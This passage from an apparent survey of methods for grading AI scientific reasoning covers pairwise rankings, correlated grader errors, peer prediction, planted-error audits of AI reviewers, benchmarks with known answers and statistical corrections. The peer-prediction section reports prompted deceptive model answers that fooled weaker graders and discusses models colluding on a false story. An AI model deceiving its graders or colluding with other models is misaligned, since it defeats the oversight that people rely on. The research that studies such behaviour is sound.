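Those mistakes mostly affect correct solutions. With Qwen3-235B, 52% of the correct model-written solutions scored above the average for their problem, compared with 90% under direct grading. For wrong solutions, the figure was at most 14%, compared with 53% under direct grading. A high usefulness score is therefore good evidence that a solution is correct, but a low score is only weak evidence that it is wrong.

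The check stops working if the related problem is so easy that the model solves it anyway, or so hard that no guide helps. On a set of easier competition problems, direct grading picked a correct solution 93.5% of the time and the usefulness check 85.6%. Son and colleagues acknowledge that writing related problems with verified answers can be nearly as hard as establishing the original answer. When models wrote the related problems instead, the usefulness check still did much better than direct grading. But models also supplied the answers and judged the candidates in that test, so that result is much weaker evidence.

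Son and colleagues tested only mathematics, where a sound method normally leads to the right answer. In the drug and dye example, a sound method can still lead to a wrong answer. Suppose the laboratory has a solved case involving another drug and another dye. Unlike Answer A, Answer B would help a model solve that case, because it describes the cell-free control. But Answer B would help just as much if the first drug did not harm cells. In experimental science, this check can therefore assess the choice of test and the steps of an inference, but not whether the conclusion about a particular drug is true.

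### Choosing the better of two responses

Two graders who cannot agree whether an explanation deserves 6 points or 7 may still agree that it is better than another one. In a pairwise comparison, an expert, a user or a model sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns many such choices into a scale. It gives each competitor *i* a score *s*ᵢ, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

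P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))]

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If *i* is one unit ahead, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. If it is two units ahead, the probability is 88%.

*SciArena* (2025) describes a platform where people vote on models' answers to questions about the scientific literature. A program then finds the model scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting half of the ties as wins for each side. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks models by their data analyses, adds a term for each response's position on the screen, since voters may favour one side.

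The formula contains only differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the votes determine neither a zero point nor a score above which a response is good. *ProReviewer* (2026) compares seven AI systems that review research papers. Its scale sets the midpoint at 1,000 by convention, and a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. For grounding, the best system scored 1,272 and the worst 760, so the best should win about 95% of comparisons with the worst. That win rate does not show that its reviews are well grounded, because a mediocre system can win nearly every comparison with a bad one.

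The same would happen if the laboratory compared only Answers A and C. C would probably rank first for its caution, although its experiment, repeating the test with more dishes, cannot settle the question. Adding a response of known quality helps, but somebody must first judge that response on its own merits. If experts have judged Answer B to be sound, for example, a new answer that beats B half the time is probably sound too.

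Judges who compare answers can assess any aspect of reasoning they can recognise, including ideas that no rubric's writers anticipated. A single vote doesn't show which aspect decided it, so it helps to ask about each one separately. In *ProReviewer*, one system came joint second for how actionable its comments were and sixth for grounding. Judges may also be responding to length or style, and fitting a scale to their votes does not remove that preference.

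### Agreement between attempts

If several attempts at a question reach the same answer, that answer seems more likely to be right. How much more likely depends on whether the attempts make their mistakes independently. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five attempts has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three attempts are:

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

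Five independent attempts raise the accuracy from 60% to 68%. If the attempts share every error, they amount to one attempt, and the accuracy stays at 60%. They would also always all agree, whereas independent attempts would all agree only 9% of the time. Strong agreement can therefore be a sign of shared errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent language models are as graders. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of *k* graders have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

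*k*ₑ = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine graders were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar graders could be worth more than 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%) and far below the 94% that Kohli calculated for independent graders. Even the unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because a third of the sentence pairs came from those that people disagreed about most.

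The same problem affects answers to quantitative questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates and found that the models tended to err on the same items in the same direction. Thirty estimates, each from a different model, would be worth about 1.65 independent ones.

An obvious remedy is to combine models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer do share more errors, but also that accurate models share more errors than inaccurate ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

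*F* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 10%, both models accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time when *r* is 0.36, 3.3% when *r* is 0.26, and 1% when their errors are independent. In tests on 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose from 8.4% to 8.9% when the models' verdicts were read another way. Choosing more accurate models may matter more than mixing families.

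Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the answers. The evaluator asks two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. Counting these cases gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because it misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

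A model's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence of accuracy. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten models would produce something, such as an example of a concept, and then judge that their own output met the request. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more mistakes from a set of physician-confirmed medical errors. Ten models are too few to show that consistency causes mistakes, but the result is a good reason not to treat consistency as a sign of accuracy.

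Disagreement can be more useful, because the evaluator can use it to decide when to withhold an answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for their diversity with other, equally capable groups. On Humanity's Last Exam, majority voting in the diverse groups produced 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. It also produced 1.2 fewer right answers, because more questions ended without a majority. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

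Agreement on a final answer can catch random errors, but it does not show whether the reasoning is sound. Five attempts may all conclude that the drug kills cells even if none mentions a control.

### Peer prediction

Counting agreement also rewards safe answers that everybody would give anyway. *Peer prediction* instead rewards a response for making other responses easier to predict. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. The inputs are a question, answers from several models, and a separate model that acts as a predictor and may be much weaker than the others. The predictor estimates how probable one model's answer (the target) is, first from the question alone and then after reading another model's answer (the source). The source's score is

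log P(target | source) − log P(target)

Each model serves as both source and target, and the scores are averaged. Suppose the target answers the dye question by proposing the cell-free control. The predictor gives this answer a probability of 10% from the question alone, and 40% when also given a source that explains how a drug can dim a dye. The source scores log 4, or about 1.39. A source that reads "more research is needed" leaves the probability at 10% and scores 0. If the target's answer was almost certain from the question alone, no source can score high by agreeing with it.

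In theory, this makes honesty each model's best strategy if the others are honest and the predictor reports its real probabilities. The basic proof assumes that all of them start with the same beliefs about how answers are correlated. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for models with different beliefs, given many participants and predictors from the same population. Neither proof covers collusion, in which several models coordinate on a false story and so make one another's answers easy to predict. "Honest" means only that a model reports what it believes. If most models share a misconception, their answers will predict one another just as well as if they were right.

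Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on about 37,000 questions from 85 domains, using the known answers only to check the results. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, larger Llama 3.1 models, up to 405 billion parameters, scored higher on average. In another test, they told some copies of a model to answer deceptively. Peer prediction still distinguished honest from deceptive answers when the participants were more than 100 times the predictor's size. Ordinary automated graders did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the graders' size.

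These results are encouraging, but all the models are now old, and the deception was prompted rather than learned from the scoring itself. The scores are also relative, like those from pairwise comparison. The method rewards relevant information that other answers reflect, so it may undervalue a correct idea that only one model has. Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed source can help predict other people's mistakes, since someone who solves a tricky problem often knows where others go wrong. It is not yet known whether a weak predictor could make that connection for an unusual experiment.

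### Planted errors

An evaluator who does not know all the flaws in a piece of work can add one and see whether a grader finds it. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did this with 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They used a language model to plant 357 errors of four types: misrepresented citations, wrong numbers, wrong mathematics and general problems such as a conflict between methods and results. Each type had subtle, clear and blatant versions. A subtle mathematical error might be a flipped sign on a minor term, while a blatant one might be an equation whose units cannot match. They made three altered copies of each paper, with four errors in each copy, and kept one clean copy to measure false alarms.

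Twelve AI reviewers then read the papers, and a panel of three models decided which errors each review had identified. The table gives the percentage of errors each reviewer found in the astrophysics papers. The long prompt gave detailed instructions for checking a paper, and the short one was a single sentence asking for a referee report.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
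|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 66.7 | 60.5 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 8.9 | 42.2 | 19.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 |

Skepthical is the researchers' own system. It always retrieves the cited papers, which probably explains its lead on citations. Claude Code could have retrieved them too but never did, according to its logs. Skepthical's overall lead is less secure, since it disappeared on the machine-learning papers. On astrophysics, GPT-5.5 reached 68.9% with a shorter version of the long prompt, too close to Skepthical's 70.6% to tell them apart.

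The clean copies matter because a reviewer that objects to everything would find every planted error. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found that three open-weight models reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read. The reviewers in the table did much better. Fewer than 9% of their objections to the clean astrophysics papers were clearly false. Mathematical objections were the least reliable, with 30% judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

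Planted flaws can also be artificially easy to detect. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) describes a first attempt in which the program added sentences that named the flaw, and the detector searched for the same phrases. The detector found 100% of the flaws, but this was no evidence that it could recognise them.

Missing information is harder to notice than a false statement. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting text. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures. This is worrying for scientific reasoning, where a common fault is a missing experiment. To test a grader on the dye question, an evaluator could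 delete the cell-free control from a sound report and see whether the grader flags its absence.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

A grader's score on planted errors predicts its performance on real work only if the planted errors resemble real ones. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, and the best system found 71.6% of them. They warn that a language model may plant the kinds of errors that other language models notice easily. They also checked 40 of the errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous, and 2 not errors.

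The most direct comparisons between planted errors and models' own errors come from computing. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) gave twelve models hardware designs containing either a planted bug or one that a language model had introduced while writing the code. The models missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 unplanned ones on the same designs. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. Checks that relied on a model's judgement withheld 70–90% of answers with planted errors, but the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that a model had produced itself. It also withheld a third to two-fifths of the unaltered correct answers, so it could barely distinguish the model's own mistakes from correct answers.

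Natural errors are not always harder than planted ones. In *DataTrace* (2026), GPT-5 identified the cause of 43% of planted faults in data systems and 70% of natural ones, though there were only ten natural incidents and they involved different kinds of faults. The three models tested ranked in the same order on planted and natural faults. *WitnessGym* (2026) found that planted software bugs looked much like historical ones to two models that were not told which were which, but this does not show that the two kinds are equally hard to find.

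Known natural errors are also an imperfect standard, because they include only the errors that somebody found. Planted errors are most useful for comparing graders and for finding the kinds of error they tend to miss, such as citation errors or omissions. They can test whether a grader notices irrelevant evidence, a faulty inference or an overconfident conclusion, but only if the evaluator thinks to plant one. A grader that detects 70% of planted errors will not necessarily find 70% of the errors in the next paper it reads.

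## Testing reasoning against experiments and later results

Planted errors test only whether graders catch the mistakes that someone thought to plant. To learn whether highly graded reasoning leads to true conclusions, evaluators need to know the true conclusions for at least some questions. They can limit the cost by simulating data for questions whose answers they know, reusing completed experiments, repeating published analyses, or paying for new experiments on only a few proposals.

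### Data with a known answer

OpenAI's *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) has 129 problems in genomics and related fields. A program simulates the data for each problem, so Li and Ho know every cause that affects the data, including the faults they added. The agent receives the data files, a little background and a quantity to estimate, and has to choose the method itself. Expert reviewers told OpenAI that a typical problem would take a person 20 to 40 hours, but grading an answer only requires comparing numbers.

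Analyses of real data are harder to mark, because two analysts may discard outliers at different, equally reasonable cut-offs and get different answers. Li and Ho adjust each simulation until all reasonable cut-offs lead to an accepted answer and plausible but wrong methods clearly miss it. They also mark against the answer that a correct analysis of the simulated data would give, which may differ from the value set in the program. Suppose a program simulates the drug and the dye with a true fall in colour of 40%, but by chance the simulated dishes show a fall of 37%. A flawless analysis would give 37%, which would be marked wrong if the accepted answer were 40% with a tolerance of two percentage points.

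In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.8 16.0% and the older GPT-5.2 4.9%. These figures may already be out of date, since OpenAI thought at the time that models might solve nearly all of the problems by the end of 2026. Li and Ho read the models' accounts of their work and found that they often identified a warning sign in the data but did not change the analysis to account for it. Stronger models differed from weaker ones more in how they responded to warning signs than in which ones they identified.

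A problem can have a known answer and still be flawed. Li and Ho withdrew three of the original GeneBench's 103 problems because of fatal faults. Outside experts then reviewed 82 of the 129 problems in the new set, and their comments led to the redesign of some because their data did not determine the answer. The other 47 had no outside review. Simulated data, like planted errors, also cover only the complications that their makers thought of.

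Anthropic's BioMysteryBench avoids that problem by hiding a known fact about real data. Vals AI, which runs benchmarks independently of the developers, describes tasks in which the model must recover a removed label, such as where a sample came from. The model can use any method, which suits biology because scientists may study the same question in different ways. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* gives the example of a diabetes drug that fails in some patients, which one scientist might study through the patients' genes and another through their gut bacteria. But the label may not be recoverable from the data. Up to five experts tried each problem, and on some problems all of them failed. A model's failure on one of those problems is weak evidence of bad reasoning. Vals AI also counts a refusal by a biology content filter as a failure, so the score partly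 measures the filter.

### Reusing finished experiments

Evaluators can avoid the expense of new experiments by using ones that laboratories have already finished. For BioBasicsBench, released on 6 November 2026, OpenAI and the enzyme-design company Ligo turned real laboratory work into 100 tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that benchmarks built on images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. The agents therefore get the raw material, such as photographs of gels and of bacterial colonies on plates, and have to interpret it, spot errors and decide whether the evidence is enough for a conclusion.

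According to DeepTech's Chinese-language article *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 66.7% of the available points, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. In one task, Astra correctly distinguished two patterns of bands on a gel but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. In another, its colony count was about 12% too high. It had missed some colonies and counted some empty spots as colonies, so the errors partly cancelled. If they had cancelled completely, checking only the total would not have revealed them.

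Old records can also be used to test whether an agent chooses good experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) takes 20 decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. The agent sees what the laboratory had on file at the time and must interpret it and commit to a next step. Its answer is then compared with the laboratory's decision, using a rubric of 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria.

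GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Across five agents, the pass rate was 47% on criteria about what something was and 21% on those about choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. In one case, a compound that kills cells also switched on a signal early, and nobody had tested whether the signal caused the cell deaths. Four of the five agents designed that test but ranked it second.

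Criteria that no agent meets may be unreasonable. To test this, Reilly and colleagues took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence of advice to each task. Astra then got all five right. This is good evidence that an agent could arrive at the laboratory's choices, but some of the hints were strong. For the cell-death task, the added sentence told the agent to rank first whichever experiment could separate a cause from a bystander, which comes close to giving the correct ranking. Astra also ran only once on each hinted task.

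The bigger difficulty is that the laboratory's decision, which serves as the reference answer, may not have been the best one. It may have reflected the budget or the materials on hand, and an agent that proposed a better experiment would lose points. In some tasks the records do support the laboratory. In one, all five agents chose a DNA preparation with a larger main peak and overlooked a broad shoulder of uncut DNA beside it, which is visible in the trace. The team also reworked tasks that a model solved easily, and its company, Gamow Labs, sells tasks of this kind, so the low scores are better evidence about these 20 decisions than about laboratory decisions in general.

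### Repeating published analyses

*BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) contains 20 tasks based on published studies in computational biology and takes its answers from those studies. The agent gets the raw data, 67 gigabytes on average, with a research objective and a general plan of methods. It must produce between 4 and 14 files, such as a table of genes whose activity changed, and a program compares each file with the published version. Edison Scientific, which built the benchmark, spent an average of $43 and 6.8 hours on each attempt, and the largest took 24 hours and cost $525. That is expensive for a computer benchmark but far less than the $53,000 per experiment spent on the cancer replications.

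In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of 13 models at 0.48, reproducing about half of the files well enough to preserve their scientific meaning. Kimi K3 scored 0.47 at less than half the cost. By mid-October, Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* page listed 20 models, so the August ranking is probably now incomplete.

Across all the models, files made directly from the raw data scored 0.30, and those that needed three or more stages of analysis scored 0.24. This drop is smaller than one might expect, given that an early mistake affects every later stage. Much of the trouble probably starts at the first stage. According to a language model that reviewed the runs, weak models often stopped too soon or kept repeating a failed step. Models with more listed faults tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.92), but the reviewer could see the grades, which may have led it to list more faults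 in low-scoring runs.

BixBench3 has to specify the methods, because a valid alternative could produce different numbers and be marked wrong. It therefore tests an agent's ability to carry out a plan but not to make one. Koch also warns that any error in the source papers becomes an error in the answer key. The disagreements among the analysts who rechecked social-science claims suggest that such errors are a realistic possibility.

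### New experiments on selected proposals

Checking an AI system's answer may require a new experiment, which someone has to pay for. When developers announce such tests, they usually report their best result. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5's changes to a DNA cloning method made it 79 times as efficient. DeepTech describes another project, in which GPT-5 designed recipes for making proteins without living cells, and Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory tested them and returned the results. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, the cost of a given amount of protein was about 40% below the previous best.

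These are real improvements, and someone who wants cheap protein has no reason to care how many recipes failed. But the best result is very little evidence of how often the model's reasoning is right. The best of many noisy measurements also tends to be partly luck, so the best recipe needs a fresh test before anyone relies on the size of the gain.

Selection distorts success rates too. Suppose a system makes 200 proposals, of which 20 would work. Scientists read them all and send 30 to the laboratory, including 12 of the 20 good ones. The laboratory reports a success rate of 12 in 30, or 40%. The system's own rate is 10%, and the rest is the scientists' judgement. In general, if a share *b* of the proposals would work, and the scientists select a share *t* of the good ones and a share *f* of the bad ones, the success rate in the laboratory is

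*bt* / [*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Here that is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09). To estimate the system's success rate, the laboratory would also have to test a random sample of the 170 rejected proposals, about 5% of which would work. Few laboratories will want to spend money on ideas they have just rejected. Without such a test, a report should at least give the number of proposals, who chose among them, and their reasons. Fang and colleagues note that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but that evidence about the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal.

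The other solution is to run every experiment the model asks for. AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), released in November 2026 by a team from 13 laboratories, connected seven models to automated equipment in real laboratories and carried out 4,079 experiments. In one kind of task, the model had to mix ingredients to match a target colour, usually within 12 rounds. With four ingredients, 3 of 54 runs in Sydney met the strict standard, and with eight, none of 54 did. These success rates are not inflated by selection, because nobody picked out the promising runs.

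These success rates come from an unusual kind of experiment, however. The team picked coloured solutions and measurements of acidity because they are cheap, quick and easy to repeat, taking about 11 minutes of machine time each. The drug and the dye would take months. The models also did much better in simulation. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimisation in the simulated laboratory and 16.46 in the real one, so it is risky to rely on simulated results alone.

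In some runs, the equipment began to deliver the wrong volumes without any warning to the model. The models got back to the target in 12 of 20 such runs. Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different colour and concluded that something in the system had changed. But it kept mixing data from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi noticed the same kind of inconsistency, put it down to noise and never recovered. A grader who saw only the final colour would record a success for Claude and a failure for Kimi, and would miss that both models noticed an inconsistency and that Claude then made a mistake in using the data.

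### Whether early grades predict results

Scientists who select proposals for the laboratory have to judge them before the experiments are run. The best-known test of such early judgments comes from research on language models. In a 2024 study of more than 100 researchers, reviewers judged ideas written by an AI system to be more novel than those written by human experts. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang examined what happened when people carried out the ideas.

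In one study, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned research idea, written either by an expert or by an AI system. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper about it. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. After the projects were carried out, the scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

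Random assignment makes this strong evidence. Nobody picked the most promising ideas, and good and bad executors were equally likely to get either kind. The most likely explanation is that proposals can sound more effective than they are, and the AI system was better at writing ones that sound effective. But the final scores were still opinions about short papers, and the reviewers before and after execution were judging slightly different things. The ideas were all about prompting language models, and the system that wrote them is now old. The study shows that grades given before ideas are tested can unfairly favour one source, but its results can't be used to estimate how large that bias would be for a current model or in cell biology.

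Scores on questions can mislead in the same way. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* covers a study from late 2025 that tested models on short questions and on whole projects in the same fields. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on questions about how to synthesise a molecule, but when models had to plan such syntheses, the routes they proposed did not work. The reverse happened with certain metal compounds, where three models did badly on the related questions but found the best candidates among millions of possibilities. The models have been superseded, but the finding is a reason to check an early grade against results in each field where someone plans to use it.

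### Forecasts

An evaluator can also ask for the result before the experiment. The forecast costs almost nothing, and the laboratory was going to do the experiment anyway. The Brier score then rewards a forecaster for reporting what it really believes. If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

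The first term on the right is the uncertainty of the event, which no report can remove. The second is the penalty for reporting something other than the true chance. If the true chance is 60%, reporting 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24 + 0 = 0.24, and reporting 0.9 gives 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Lower scores are better, so exaggerating makes the score worse on average.

Overstating confidence can easily improve the score on a single forecast. Answer B's 60% forecast scored 0.16 when the drug turned out to kill cells. A 90% forecast would have scored 0.01, where lower is better, even if 60% was the right probability given the evidence.

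Adding more cases corrects this, but slowly. Suppose every case has a true chance of 60%, and one forecaster always reports 0.6 while another always reports 0.9. Their average scores should differ by 0.09, but it takes about 43 cases for that difference to reach twice its standard error. Over 21 cases, the overconfident forecaster will have the better score about one time in ten.

Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an internal evaluation built on 21 experimental results from seven academics. The academics obtained the results in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared them publicly. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

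In any forecasting test based on published papers, the model may have read the answers in training. Private results avoid this problem. Evaluators can also use only papers that appeared after a model's training data end, but then they need new papers for each new model. The drawback of private results is a small sample. The 21 forecasts may also carry less information than 21 independent ones, because results from the same academic may resemble one another. OpenAI calls the evaluation exploratory, which seems right, since it could reveal a wildly overconfident model but is unlikely to reveal a modest difference between two good ones.

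In the much larger test by Igoe and colleagues, two frontier models ranked hypotheses fairly well but gave inaccurate probabilities. A laboratory can use such a ranking to choose which of ten experiments to run first, but it needs accurate probabilities to decide whether a single experiment is worth the money.

### Declining to answer

A forecaster can report a 60% chance that a drug kills cells, but a laboratory sometimes has to decide whether to act as if it does. If a right verdict scores 1 point, a wrong one scores −3 and no verdict scores 0, then giving a verdict raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Under this scoring, Answer B should not include a verdict until someone has run the control.

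When a system can decline to answer, *coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a system gets 70 of 100 claims right when it has to answer them all. If it withholds its 40 lowest-confidence verdicts and gets 51 of the other 60 right, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk falls from 30% to 15%. Both measures are necessary because a system that answers only one easy question can have a selective risk of zero.

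*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) applies this to scientific claims and biomedical questions. A language model splits a claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true and marks the critical ones. A second, smaller model compares each condition with sentences from the literature and estimates how strongly they support or contradict it. The system rejects the claim if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, accepts it if the evidence supports them all, and otherwise reports that there is too little information. Its confidence is the largest gap, in either direction, between the strongest support and the strongest contradiction for any one critical condition. It abstains when this confidence is below a threshold.

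Abdaljalil and colleagues found that six language models differed only modestly in accuracy when no verdicts were withheld. Withholding the least confident verdicts reduced the error substantially, even at moderate coverage. They conclude that knowing when the evidence is sufficient matters more than picking the best model. That holds for the models and the two datasets they used, but the choice of model might well matter more if one were much stronger.

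The dye example shows a weakness in their measure of confidence. Suppose "the drug kills cells" has two critical conditions, that the colour is weaker in the treated dishes and that the drug does not dim the dye. The evidence strongly supports the first, with a difference of 0.94, but doesn't address the second. The system uses the largest difference as its confidence, so its confidence is still 0.94. For a claim, the rules would still give the verdict "too little information". For a yes-or-no question, they require only that one critical condition is supported and none of the others is contradicted, so the system would answer "yes". If it used the smallest difference instead, it would abstain.

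### One result and one argument

Sound reasoning often leads to a failed experiment. If Answer B's 60% estimate is right, the drug will not kill the cells in four out of ten such cases, even though B's argument is just as good in those cases. An experiment can also fail for reasons unrelated to the idea, as when the cancer replication team could not get enough cells to carry the added gene.

A single experimental result is weak evidence of how well a system reasons, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a good reasoner's proposals succeed 30% of the time and a poor one's 10%, and that a system is initially equally likely to be either. One success multiplies the odds that it is good by 3, which raises the probability from 50% to 75%. One failure multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, which lowers the probability only to 44%. Three successes in ten proposals, the number expected of a good reasoner,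 raise it only to 82%. When most good ideas fail, a failure is very weak evidence, so a laboratory that drops a system after two or three failures has learned very little about it.

The experimental result used for grading may itself be wrong. If a model's answer casts justified doubt on a published effect, it may keep a low score until someone repeats the experiment, which sometimes never happens.

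Evaluators who want to compare arguments with results should therefore have experts grade the arguments, and make those grades final, before the experts learn the results. In the physics study, graders who received a wrong answer labelled as correct found faults in the middle of sound solutions. A cell biologist who already knows that the drug only dimmed the dye may consider Answer B's 60% a serious mistake, while one who knows that the drug killed the cells may find it too cautious.

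## Combining a few expert grades with many automated ones

Few laboratories can pay experts to grade every argument before the results come in. More often, an automated grader scores them all and experts score a small sample. The automated average may be systematically too high or too low, and the experts' average varies a good deal depending on which arguments are in the sample.

The usual measure of that variation is the *standard error*, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would approach with unlimited data. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample of all the questions it might have contained. If a model passes a share *b* of *n* tasks, the standard error is √[*b*(1 − *b*)/*n*]. For the 25% pass rate on the 60 tasks of FrontierScience-Research, this is 5.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval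 (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 14% to 36%. For the 36.1% pass rate on LifeSciBench's 750 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 points. Averaging several attempts at each task narrows these intervals somewhat. The intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but not the error from a grader that is too lenient on all of them.

### Correcting the automated average

Statisticians call the combined method *prediction-powered inference*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for cases where a machine-learning system makes cheap predictions of something expensive to measure. For a simple average, it uses a formula long familiar in survey sampling. The evaluator takes the average automated grade and adds the average difference between expert and automated grades on a random sample:

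*θ̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *ĝ*ⱼ + (1/*n*) Σ (*g*ᵢ − *ĝ*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of responses that only the automated grader has scored, and *ĝ*ⱼ is its grade for response *j* among them. Experts and the automated grader have both scored *n* other responses, and *g*ᵢ and *ĝ*ᵢ are the expert and automated grades for response *i* of these. The result, *θ̂*, estimates the average grade that experts would give if they graded every response.

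Suppose automated grades average 0.62 on 1,000 responses. On another 100 responses, drawn at random from the same source, expert grades average 0.50 and automated grades average 0.60. The automated grades are 0.10 too high on average in this sample, so the corrected estimate is 0.62 − 0.10 = 0.52.

The two groups of responses are separate, so the variances of the two terms add:

Var(*θ̂*) = *a*²/*N* + *d*²/*n*

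where *a* is the standard deviation of the automated grades and *d* is the standard deviation of the differences between expert and automated grades. If *a* is 0.28 and *d* is 0.15, the variance is 0.0784/1,000 + 0.0225/100 = 0.000303, and the standard error is its square root, about 0.017. If the expert grades have a standard deviation of 0.30, the 100 expert grades alone would give 0.30/√100 = 0.030. To reach 0.017 without the automated grader, the evaluator would need about 300 expert grades (0.09/0.000303).

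About three-quarters of the remaining variance comes from the 100 differences, so even a million more automated grades would lower the standard error only to 0.015. The consistency of the automated grader's errors matters more than their size. If the grader were exactly 0.30 too generous on every response, *d* would be 0 and a single expert grade would be enough to correct its grades.

If the errors are erratic, the correction can do more harm than good. With a *d* of 0.35, the standard error in the example would be 0.036, worse than with the experts alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, prevent this by giving the automated grades a weight, *λ*:

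*θ̂* = expert average + *λ* × (automated average on the *N* responses − automated average on the *n* responses)

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 removes the automated grades from the estimate. The evaluator estimates the best weight from the data. It is about 0.85 in the original example, which hardly changes the result. For the erratic grader it is about 0.27, which lowers the standard error to 0.029.

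The expert grades used for the correction must be separate from any used to improve the automated grader's prompt. If the prompt was adjusted to fit the 100 expert-graded responses, the grader will probably grade them more accurately than the other 1,000, which would make the correction too small.

### How much a grader can save

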